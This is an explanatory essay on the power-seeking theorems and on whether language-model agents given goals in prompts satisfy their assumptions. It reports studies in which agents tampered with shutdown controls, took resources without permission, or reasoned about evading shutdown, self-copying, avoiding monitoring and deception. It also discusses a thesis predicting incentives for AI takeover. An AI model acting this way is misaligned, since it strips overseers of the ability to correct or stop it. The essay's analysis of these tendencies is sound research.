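# Testing the power-seeking theorems with language-model agents

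## Instrumental convergence, reward functions and language-model agents

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to want many of the same things as means to those goals, such as resources and their own continued operation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed it in 2008, and in *The Superintelligent Will* the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave it the wording that most later writers use. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, showing that in certain formal decision problems most goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. That result and its successors are called power-seeking theorems. They concern ideal decision-makers in small, fully specified worlds. Many of the AI agents now in use are language models that receive a goal as a few sentences of text,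 and they may not meet the theorems' assumptions.

### What the thesis claims

People with goals as different as buying a house, training as a doctor and feeding the hungry would all get further with more money, and a stranger who knew nothing about them could guess this. Bostrom argued more generally that some things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one example, because even an agent that places no value on its own existence can usually do more for a future goal if it is still around.

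In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the argument with the example of a chess robot. If its goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. Omohundro acknowledged exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but set them aside as irrelevant to most real systems. They are harder to set aside in the mathematics, because a count over all possible goals has to include them.

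Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with many goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Thorstad grants that money would serve many of a person's goals, but points out that it doesn't follow that the person would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because most people also care about fairness and the welfare of others. Showing that power is useful therefore doesn't establish how much power an agent will seek or what it will give up to get it.

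Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis but finds that its predictions are limited. In many situations, ranking an agent's options by power requires knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive when an agent has a real chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which a model in a typical experiment does not have.

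The theorems mostly close the gap between the two claims by assuming that agents are optimal. An optimal agent does whatever best serves its goal, and that goal already includes everything it cares about, including any scruples. So if keeping its options open best serves its goal, an optimal agent will do so, but a real agent is not guaranteed to.

### A world with eight states

The theorems use terms from the Markov decision process (MDP), a formal model of step-by-step choice. A small example, adapted from the one that Turner and colleagues use, illustrates most of the ideas needed to understand them.

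A robot stands in a hallway. It can go through the left door, go through the right door, or switch itself off permanently. Each door leads to the entrance of a room with an upper and a lower corner, and the robot can't return to the hallway. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either corner indefinitely or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower corner, but it must leave the upper corner on the step after it arrives.

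This world has eight *states*: the hallway, the two entrances, the four corners and "off". The robot's *actions* are the moves available to it in each state. Each move here has only one possible result, but in general an MDP gives probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the current state and the chosen action. "Off" is a *terminal state*, meaning the robot can never leave it, and the theorems represent shutdown this way. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every state, for example "go right, walk to the upper corner, stay there".

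A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. In the theorems that assignment is the whole of the agent's goal. Suppose the upper right corner has a reward of 3, "off" has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0. The robot collects the reward of whatever state it is in at each step, and the *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), sets how much later rewards count. It is a number between 0 and 1, and the value of a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

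R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

An *optimal policy* maximizes this total. Switching off earns 1 per step from the first step onward, a total of γ/(1−γ). Walking to the upper right corner earns 3 per step, but only from the second step onward, so its total is 3γ²/(1−γ). At γ = 0.2 the totals are 0.25 and 0.15, so the optimal policy is to switch off. At γ = 0.9 they are 9 and 24.3, so the optimal policy is to go right. The two totals are equal at γ = 1/3. A discount factor near 1 amounts to a long horizon, so the extra step to the corner hardly matters and the total depends almost entirely on where the robot ends up.

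Swapping the two rewards, so that "off" has 3 and the corner has 1, makes switching off optimal at every discount factor above zero. The theorems allow some goals to favour shutdown. They compare how many versions of a goal, made by shuffling its rewards among the states, favour shutdown with how many favour staying on.

### Agents made from language models

A language model on its own produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop, in which software gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, the model writes out an action, and the software executes the action and returns the result as more text. The loop repeats until the task ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AI agents as systems designed to pursue goals, "often specified by users in natural language". It uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools agents are given, such as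 memory or a web browser, and the code that connects those tools to the model.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a test suite for agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. One task asks the agent to finish and submit some data analyses before its virtual machine, a simulated computer, goes out of service. The agent can request an extension and submit through the official tool. It can also tamper with the shutdown controls to keep the machine running, which the rules forbid in most versions of the task. The agent's goal is given as a passage of instructions rather than a table that assigns a numerical reward to each state.

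An agent's behavior also depends on more than its prompt. Across ten models and 1,680 runs, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted 86 cases (5.1%) of tampering, taking resources without permission or similar shortcuts. Two Gemini models produced about two thirds of them. All ten models faced the same tasks through the same software, so most of the difference presumably lies in the models, though the researchers note that the software may suit some models better than others. They also say that their label for these cases describes a type of action and leaves its cause open.

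Models differ because of how developers train them. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then adjusts the model with example answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some grasp of what they want. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, with its own traits and preferences. They are unsure how complete this account is, but if it is even roughly right, the Assistant already has goals before a prompt gives it another.

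In an informal chat, Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on moral grounds, which a reward function that counted only cancer cures would not include. One chat is weak evidence about what an agent with real tools would do, but it does show a *trained disposition* (a tendency from training that operates whatever goal the prompt sets) overriding a *prompted goal* (the objective in the instructions).

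Better evidence comes from holding the prompts fixed and varying the training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 snapshots of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive points in its post-training. Each snapshot answered the same 76 test items, and a second model judged whether the answers contained reasoning that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, such as reasoning about evading shutdown or self-copying. The rate was 25.0% after training on example answers, rose to 46.1% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% in the finished model. Between the first snapshot and the last, such reasoning disappeared from the answers to 13 items and appeared in the answers to 3 others.

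The exact levels are somewhat uncertain because a different judge model agreed with the first on about 69% of the labels on average and on only 55% at the peak. They also measure written answers to test questions, not what an agent does with tools. Still, the items never changed, so the fall from the first snapshot to the last must come from training. A researcher who tested only the snapshot at step 200 would have formed a very different view of how this model behaves when given a goal.

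### Three predictions, and what a test can reach

People usually draw three predictions from the theorems. The first is that if an agent is given many different goals, one at a time, then for most of those goals it should make the choice that leaves more options open. In the hallway world, that means going right more often than left, since the right-hand room allows everything the left-hand room does and a little more.

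The second prediction is that power-seeking grows with the horizon. At γ = 0, only the reward in the next state counts for the robot. If rewards are random, with the same odds for every state, the left and right entrances are equally likely to be the better choice. What lies beyond the doors starts to matter only with a longer horizon. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

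The third prediction is that agents avoid shutdown. Over a very long horizon, the hallway robot is effectively choosing where to settle, and it can stay put in four states: "off", one corner on the left and two on the right. If eight different rewards are shuffled among the eight states, "off" is the best of those four in only a quarter of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues make the same argument about the video game Pac-Man, where "game over" is a single state and staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's own score.

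All three are claims about tendencies across goals, so a test with a single prompted goal can't provide much evidence about any of them. An agent whose one goal happens to favour "off" will switch itself off. As Thorstad points out, we can't infer much about what that agent will do from the fact that most rearrangements of its goal would favour something else.

If a proper test with many goals found that the model switches itself off under nearly all of them, the result would count against the *applicability claim*, the empirical claim that this model, with these prompts and in this text world, meets a theorem's assumptions. It would not refute the theorems, because no model's behaviour can refute a valid proof. Similarly, if surveyors measure a triangle on the globe and find that its angles add up to more than 180 degrees, they have shown that the globe's surface doesn't meet Euclid's assumptions,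 but they haven't refuted his proof.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their results cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, but wrote that they expected the main conclusions to generalise. Turner and Tadepalli later loosened the assumptions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, because the real world is not fully observable and trained agents need not come close to maximising reward. Turner has since become much more doubtful about the original result. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that had presented it, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's complaint was about the word "reward". In the theorems, a reward function is the goal that the agent optimises. When developers train a real model, reward is a score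 they use to adjust the model's internal settings, and the finished model need not pursue that score, or anything that works like a reward function. For a language-model agent, the first question is whether a goal typed into a prompt is any closer to the reward function in the theorems.

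## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The proofs of the power-seeking theorems compare rearrangements of a reward function's values and do not depend on what the goal is about.

### POWER as average success

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their formal measure, POWER, starts from the optimal value V(s, γ), which is the largest discounted total that any policy can earn from state s under a reward function R. They average this over a distribution D of reward functions and make two adjustments:

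POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into something like a reward per step.

Suppose every state in the hallway world gets its own random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that is off has only one future, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single random number. In either corner of the right-hand room, the robot can settle wherever the reward is higher, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. In the lower left corner, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because from there it can collect the upper corner's reward only every other step. One action counts as seeking more POWER than another if it leads,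 on average, to states with at least as much POWER.

Moves that the agent can immediately undo hardly change its POWER over long horizons. If two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A long-horizon test of POWER-seeking therefore needs choices that are hard to undo.

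The definition also assumes an agent that can find the best policy for any goal. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe a world with an astronomical number of actions, where one state leads to two endings that are easy to find and another leads to three, two of which require one exact action each. The second state has more POWER, but an agent that is still learning the environment effectively has more options in the first. They also define a variant of POWER based on the policies an agent actually knows, but their main theorems use the original.

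*Empowerment* is an older measure, from information theory, of how strongly an agent's actions influence what it observes n steps later. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about at that step. It involves no goals, and the researcher has to choose n. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, however large n gets. In another, two states have equal empowerment at every n, although one gives the agent more control over the path it takes.

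POWER also has a weakness, because it depends on D. If D contains only the goal that rewards "off", then "off" has as much POWER as any state can have. Turner and colleagues needed a way to say that "off" generally has less POWER without committing to one distribution.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

They solved this by comparing each goal with its rearrangements. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of reward functions you can make by shuffling its values among the states. The goal from the earlier example, with a 3, a 1 and six 0s, has an orbit of 56 goals, because the 3 can go in any of eight states and the 1 in any of the remaining seven. Distributions over reward functions also have orbits, defined in the same way.

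Going right is optimal over going left for *most* goals, in the theorems' sense, if the following holds in every orbit:

(number of goals for which right is optimal and left is not) ≥ (number of goals for which left is optimal and right is not)

The count excludes goals for which the two actions tie, and the inequality holds even if equal numbers of the remaining goals favor each action. But it has to hold in every orbit, so no choice of reward values can reverse it.

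In the orbit of 56 goals, at γ = 0.9, the best first move is right for 23 goals, left for 23 and "off" for 10. The tie between right and left satisfies the definition. If we change the 1 to a 2, the numbers become 25 for right, 20 for left and 11 for "off". The three goals for which left is no longer best all put the 3 in the upper left corner. The robot can be in that corner only every other step, so it averages about 1.5 per step, which is more than a steady 1 somewhere else but less than a steady 2.

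The count gives every arrangement equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Thorstad illustrates the problem with the choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If someone values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, the orbit contains that goal and a second one with the values swapped, which favours robbery. That doesn't mean this person could easily have turned out a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime but does little to make a crime more likely.

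### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 is the basis for the claim that most goals favour keeping options open. It applies when one action's possible futures contain a copy of another's. In the hallway world, the entrance, upper corner and lower corner of the left-hand room each have a counterpart in the right-hand room. Anything the robot can do in the left-hand states, it can also do in their counterparts on the right. In the right-hand room, it has the additional option of staying in the upper corner.

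If left is optimal for a goal and right is not, swapping the rewards of each pair makes right better than left, because whatever made the left-hand room attractive is now on the right, where the robot can still take full advantage of it. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so each goal that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Every orbit therefore has at least as many goals favouring right as left, and because of the extra option, some orbits have more, such as the one that came out 25 to 20.

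The result holds at every discount factor. It requires that the robot can reach the states beyond the two doors only through those doors. A companion result shows that going right also seeks more POWER for most distributions, provided that the robot can't return to the hallway after going left. Turner and colleagues say the copying condition is hard to satisfy, and irregular chance events can break it.

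The proposition doesn't cover "off", even though "off" seems to offer the least. A robot that switches off collects its reward from the first step, while one heading for a corner must first pass through an entrance, so no relabelling turns one future into the other. A goal that gives a reward of 1 to six states and 0 to the other two can be arranged in 28 ways. At any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, seven of these arrangements make "off" optimal and going right suboptimal, while only six do the reverse. Thorstad's summary that most goals favour either door over shutdown at every discount factor is therefore too strong.

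Thorstad also writes the comparisons as a chain, with right ahead of left and left ahead of "off". Turner and colleagues warn against reading their POWER rankings that way. Each comparison holds for most goals, but those goals can differ between comparisons.

### Average reward and shutdown

Turner and colleagues derive their shutdown result for agents that maximise average reward over an endless future. In this limiting case, γ = 1, only the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state matters. The hallway robot can settle in one of the four states where it can stay put, or it can keep alternating between the two corners of a room.

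Theorem 6.13 compares sets of these long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of another, and the remaining outcomes worth considering involve none of the same states, the best average reward lies in the larger set for most reward functions. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than the first. With two or more others, the tendency is strict in at least some orbits.

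The count is now very different for the goal with six 1s and two 0s. Right beats "off" in seven arrangements, loses in one and ties in the other 20. Six of the seven arrangements that favoured "off" before did so only because the right-hand entrance had a reward of 0, and a one-step loss doesn't affect average reward.

Turner and colleagues left it to future work to connect these results to discount factors (γ) just below 1. If a goal has a single best long-run outcome, a high enough γ favors the same outcome as average reward, but how high γ needs to be depends on the goal.

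The corollary applies to the upper right corner as much as to "off". Most goals favour ending up somewhere other than that corner, though the robot may well pass through it. Because the robot can't leave "off", it has to avoid entering that state to end up anywhere else. The argument for shutdown avoidance therefore depends on representing shutdown as one state with no exit, in a world with other states where the robot can stay.

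### When POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues show by counterexample that optimal agents don't always go where POWER is highest. An agent with γ = 1 can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. Going north is optimal with a probability of 1/3, and going north-east with a probability of 2/3.

A simple layout produces these numbers. Suppose the agent can settle in the north state or walk on from there to the north-east state, which leads to two more places to settle. From the north it has three possible outcomes, and the best of three random rewards averages 3/4. From the north-east it has two, and the better of them averages 2/3. But going north makes sense only if the north state is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, the agent could reach the best state more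 directly by another route.

POWER and optimality rank the actions differently here because POWER averages how well the agent can do, whereas optimality measures how often an action is best. The rankings agree when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Checking whether an agent picks the option with the highest POWER therefore bears on the theorems only when the choice has this structure.

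### Pac-Man with three endings

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the counting with a version of Pac-Man with three endings: dying to a ghost, getting a cherry or getting an apple. A goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and the six possible assignments form an orbit. The table shows what three kinds of agent do under each goal. The maximiser picks the highest value, the minimiser picks the lowest, and the satisficer picks at random among endings worth at least 3.

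| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies | survives | 50% survival |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies | survives | 50% survival |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives | survives | 50% survival |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survives | survives | 50% survival |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives | dies | survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survives | dies | survives |

The maximiser survives under four of the six goals. Under the goal in the top row, death is best. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping the values of death and the apple makes the apple best. The same two swaps turn the goal in the second row into two further goals under which the maximiser survives. Each goal that leads to death therefore yields two survival goals that the other does not, so survival goals outnumber death goals by at least two to one.

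The minimiser picks the worst ending it can get, and it also survives under four of the six goals. The satisficer is certain to survive under two goals and has an even chance under the other four. No goal makes death more likely than survival, so more goals still favour survival than favour death, although only a third of them favour survival.

### Retargetable decision-makers

Rearranging the goal can change what each of these agents chooses. Let A be a set of outcomes, such as death, and B another set, such as the two fruits. A decision-maker is *simply retargetable* from A to B if, for every goal that makes A the likelier choice, the same permutation produces a goal that makes B likelier.

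The n-fold version gives a stronger result. For each orbit, it requires n permutations that meet three conditions whenever they act on a goal that favours A:

1. Each permutation produces a goal under which the decision-maker is likelier to choose B than A.
2. The new goal belongs to the set of goals under consideration.
3. Different permutations never produce the same goal, even if they start from different ones.

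Every orbit therefore contains at least n times as many goals favouring B as goals favouring A. The proof generalises the Pac-Man argument. Each goal that favours A comes with n goals that favour B, and the third condition ensures that none of these is counted twice. The proof uses only which set the decision-maker is more likely to choose from under each goal, so it doesn't assume optimality. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, builds on the same three conditions.

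The second condition would fail if the first three rows of the table were the only goals anyone could give Pac-Man. The maximiser would then die under two of the three. The swaps would still redirect it, but some of them would lead to goals outside the permitted set.

An agent that picks one of the three endings at random survives with probability 2/3 whatever its goal. It never favours death, so there is nothing to redirect, and it meets the definition trivially. Turner and Tadepalli contrast it with a "stubborn" agent that always chooses death. No rearrangement changes that agent's choice, so it isn't retargetable from death to survival. An agent that always chose the cherry would also meet the definition trivially, because it never favours death. An agent can therefore meet the definition even if its goal has no influence on what it does.

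Choosing a random ending is also different from pressing random buttons. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a random destination, which still requires staying on the road, and the second to turning the steering wheel at random.

They prove that the tendency holds for any agent whose choices depend only on the expected values of its options, provided that B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the overall set of options unchanged. Such agents include maximisers, minimisers and satisficers, as well as agents that usually but not always choose the better option. They also settle a question from the earlier paper by showing that more options produce a stronger tendency. If going right offers 500 copies of what going left offers, at least 500 times as many goals in every orbit favour going right as favour going left.

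Changing what the permutations rearrange can reverse the theorems' prediction. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four lead to death. If the permutations rearrange rewards for actions, an agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward will choose one of those four under most goals, and die. But if they rearrange rewards for the situations the agent could end up in later, most goals favour climbing down and staying alive.

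An agent also has to be capable enough for a change in rewards to change its behavior. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, couldn't train an agent to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Shuffling the rewards for the game's items can't get such an agent to visit other rooms. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and there is a key in the first room and a sword in one of the others. If the key is worth more, the trained agent may stay in the first room, but training with the two values swapped makes it leave to get the sword.

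### What the proofs leave open

The proofs don't establish the conjecture about accumulating resources at the expense of others. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking tends to disempower other agents. Thorstad points out that having more POWER just means being in a better position to achieve one's goals, which might include saving the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

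Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The prediction appears in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes both sets of theorems. It goes well beyond the proofs because it requires a claim about what the real world makes possible for such an AI, and the theorems take the structure of the world as given.

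Another gap is partial observability: an agent in an MDP sees the complete state, but most real tasks hide some of it. Turner and colleagues left partial observability for later work. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem doesn't require a finite world, and in Montezuma's Revenge they attach rewards to what appears on the screen. But they said they did not see how to apply the theorem to partially observable worlds with infinitely many states.

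Turner and Tadepalli prove only some of their claims about learned behaviour. They show that a simple learner, which tries the five opening actions in Montezuma's Revenge and then settles on the one that seems best, is 4-fold retargetable away from any single action. For more capable algorithms, they rely partly on informal argument. They expect, but don't prove, that a procedure that gradually approaches one with a power-seeking tendency will show the tendency after a finite time. They also speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent.

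Tarsney objects that the theorems in this literature assume an agent that maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards over time. Turner and Tadepalli's general counting theorem is less restrictive, since it allows any parameter that can be permuted. But in their analysis of learning, that parameter is the reward used in training, and each permutation means retraining the agent, whereas a language model receives a prompt after training.

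## Whether a prompted goal can stand in for a reward function

Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem works with any parameter that can be permuted, so an experimenter can leave a trained model unchanged and set the parameter through the prompt. This would avoid both Turner's objection to the word "reward" and Tarsney's objection about training.

Suppose θ is the set of values that a prompt assigns to the possible outcomes, and f(B | θ) is the probability that the model then picks an outcome from the set B. A researcher can estimate f by running the same prompt many times, then check for retargetability by swapping the stated values. This test depends only on how the model's choices change with the values, not on whether the model "really" has the goal in its prompt.

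### Six prompts for Pac-Man

The Pac-Man example with three endings translates easily into prompts. In one prompt, death is worth 10 points, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, and the model's task is to score as many points as it can. Rearranging the numbers gives an orbit of six prompts. A model that simply follows the numbers behaves like the maximiser and dies only under the two prompts where death is worth 10 points.

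A real model's choices also depend on its training, which included a lot of text in which dying in a game is bad. As a crude approximation, suppose the model adds a fixed bonus b to the stated value of death and then picks the ending with the highest total. The bonus is negative if training taught the model to avoid dying.

| Bonus b for dying | Prompts (of six) under which Pac-Man dies |
|---|---|
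| below −5 | 0 |
| between −5 and 5 | 2 |
| between 5 and 10 | 4 |
| above 10 | 6 |

A count of four survivals doesn't show that the model is neutral about dying, because the second row includes models with a bonus of 4 or −4 as well as those with no bonus. With b below −5, the stated values no longer affect whether Pac-Man lives. He survives under all six prompts, which could be mistaken for an unusually strong version of the predicted tendency if only the survivals were counted. With b above 10, the model is "stubborn" in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, because no rearrangement of the points saves Pac-Man.

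The most informative prompts are therefore the two that make death the best ending, since a model that follows the stated goal has to die under them. Another check is to multiply all the stated values by 10. This would not change the choices of an agent that follows the numbers, but a model with b = 7 would go from dying under four prompts to dying under two.

Trained dispositions needn't work like a bonus. A refusal is more like a rule that holds however many points are at stake, and OpenAI reports that improvements from some of its alignment training persist under adversarial pressure. Refusals make it hard to meet the theorem's requirement that each permuted goal belong to the set under consideration. Suppose the three outcomes are shutting down on schedule, disabling the shutdown script and copying oneself to another server. Two of the six prompts make shutdown the best outcome, and a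 model with safety training may well refuse the other four. If the researcher discards the refusals, only the two prompts that favour shutdown are left, and the swaps that should produce goals favouring survival lead to prompts the model won't accept. If the researcher keeps the refusals, each one looks like a choice to shut down, because the model does nothing and the machine shuts down on schedule.

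The theorem's remaining condition is that the swaps never turn two different goals into the same one. This is arithmetic, so it holds for the prompts if it holds for the numbers in them. But a prompt also has wording and lists the options in some order. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, it will appear to favor that option regardless of its value until the researcher shuffles the order as well as the values.

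### Why a list of goals is not an orbit

Goals that people might actually give a model would make a more natural test, but they don't form an orbit. For Pac-Man, these might be "get the apple", "get the cherry", "eat as much fruit as possible" and "survive as long as you can". A competent player stays alive under all four. Adding forty more such goals wouldn't help, because an orbit has to include the versions that rank death highest, and hardly anyone would write those. A score of 44 to 0 for survival would reflect what people ask for. That may well be more useful to know about deployed agents, but the theorem is about how many of the goals in an orbit favor survival.

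Thorstad objected that orbits give full weight to goals nobody is likely to have. A human-written list has the reverse problem, because it leaves those goals out and so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

A goal written as a sentence also leaves most values unstated. "Get the apple" puts the apple first but doesn't rank the cherry against death. The model has to fill in the rest from its training, and those values stay the same when the researcher swaps "apple" for "cherry". Most of the goal therefore stays fixed, whereas the six numerical prompts changed everything except the bonus.

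Writing out every value would fix that, but only in small worlds. Ten different values can be assigned to ten outcomes in 3,628,800 ways, so a researcher would have to draw a sample. In a world with a trillion states, nobody could write out even one full assignment of values.

### Goals about features

People get around this by naming some feature of the world, such as profit or the number of tests that pass. Formally, such a goal gives each feature a weight, and the reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features:

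R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ₁(s) is the amount of the first feature in state s, and w₁ is that feature's weight in the goal. The available permutations now swap weights between features. They can no longer swap the rewards of an arbitrary pair of states, which can remove the symmetry that the theorems rely on.

In the hallway world, "off" was the best state to settle in for a quarter of the arrangements when rewards could be moved freely among the states. Suppose instead that goals can depend only on whether the robot is on or off. There are then two weights, which can be arranged in two ways, and one of those arrangements makes "off" best. The share of goals that favour shutdown rises from a quarter to a half, although the building has not changed.

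Features can also strengthen a tendency. If goals depend only on whether the robot is in an upper corner, in a lower corner or somewhere else, the right-hand room is never worse than the left-hand one, because the only relevant difference is that the right-hand room lets the robot stay in an upper corner. Going right is better for every goal that rewards upper corners more than lower ones, and otherwise the two doors tie. When rewards could differ from state to state, some goals favoured the left.

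In other cases the theorems give no guarantee. Suppose that every state in the right-hand room gives the robot some gold and some silver, and every state in the left-hand room takes some of both away. Positive weights on the two metals send the robot right, and negative weights send it left. Swapping the weights on gold and silver changes neither choice, so an orbit with two negative weights consists entirely of goals that favour the left. Nearly all the goals people would write send the robot right, but that is because few people would ask an agent to get rid of its gold, and it doesn't follow from counting permutations.

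Prompts also specify how agents should behave on the way to a goal, and the theorems don't handle this well. For example, a robot might have two buttons, one of which switches it off permanently, and a goal that assigns a value to each possible sequence of three presses. Pressing buttons after the robot is off does nothing, but the goal can still value those presses differently. Of the eight sequences, four begin with each button. If the values can move freely among the sequences, exactly as many arrangements favour pressing "off" first as favour pressing the other button first, so the tendency to stay on disappears. An instruction like "don't edit the shutdown script" is a small part of such a goal, because it attaches a value to an action whatever the outcome.

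### Changing the means and keeping the goal

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested how much instructions of this sort matter, using InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 hand-written scenarios meant to draw out the behaviour that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The scenarios cover shutdown evasion, hacking, self-replication, avoiding monitoring, deception and a category called "strategic alignment".

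Hoscilowicz added one of two short suffixes to each prompt. The "pro-instrumental" suffix prioritized completing the objective without interruption and encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, for example by keeping control of the resources it needed. The "anti-instrumental" suffix required transparency and compliance with overrides, and it forbade deception, shutdown resistance, replication and similar behavior.

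The models were six versions of Qwen3, an open-weight family, with about 4 billion or 30 billion parameters. The Base versions had only pre-training, the Instruct versions had further training to follow instructions, and the Thinking versions had training for longer reasoning. Each model wrote one answer per prompt. A judge model, GPT-5.2, labelled an answer as instrumental if it proposed or endorsed such strategies. It separately labelled refusals on grounds of safety, ethics or policy.

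| Qwen3 version | Instrumental, pro suffix | Instrumental, anti suffix | Refusals, pro suffix | Refusals, anti suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 11.27% | 5.63% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 5.63% | 2.82% |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 0.00% | 2.82% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 12.68% | 19.72% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 9.86% | 21.13% |

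The suffix changed the rate by 79 percentage points for 30B Instruct but by only 35 for 30B Base. The Base models hadn't learned to follow instructions reliably, so a smaller effect makes sense. In the larger Instruct and Thinking models, part of the drop came with a rise in refusals to about a fifth of answers.

The counts behind these percentages are small. The two figures for 30B Instruct match 58 and 2 answers out of 71, so five of the 76 scenarios seem to be missing. The 65.91% for 4B Base must be 29 out of 44. That total is smaller because Hoscilowicz excluded gibberish and other unusable answers, which only the Base models produced. Hoscilowicz also reports that the larger post-trained models had lower rates than the smaller ones under the anti-instrumental suffix. For the Instruct models, though, the difference is one answer, two versus three, and Hoscilowicz advises against interpreting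 gaps of a few percentage points. The gaps between the two suffixes are far larger than that.

These results are evidence of steerability, which Hoscilowicz defines as how effectively an intervention can shift a system's behaviour, but not of retargetability in the theorem's sense. That is because the final goal in each scenario stayed the same, and only the instruction about which means to use changed. The pro-instrumental suffix more or less asks for the behaviour that the judge counts, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is about behaviour that agents arrive at unprompted. The experiment also had no condition without a suffix, so we can't tell how often the final goals alone would have produced that behaviour.

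A ban on resisting shutdown changes an optimal agent's goal, because that goal includes everything the agent cares about. The theorem doesn't cover this change, however, because it compares goals only within an orbit, the set of goals produced by shuffling the same values among outcomes. Suppose a goal assigns 10, 5 and 0 to three outcomes, and the first involves resisting shutdown. A ban might lower the first value to −100, and no shuffling of 10, 5 and 0 produces −100, 5 and 0. To test retargetability with the same scenarios, a researcher would leave the instructions about means alone and swap the values of the outcomes.

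Still, a model whose rate of instrumental answers falls from 82% to 3% because of a few extra sentences doesn't have a fixed disposition to produce such answers in these scenarios. It may have a strong disposition to follow the prompt, which would also help with a permutation test if that disposition extends to tables of points.

### Whether the goal lasts

The theorems also assume that the goal stays the same from the first step to the last. A reward function is fixed by definition, but a prompted goal sits at the top of a transcript that gets longer with every action, and everything added after it also influences what the agent does.

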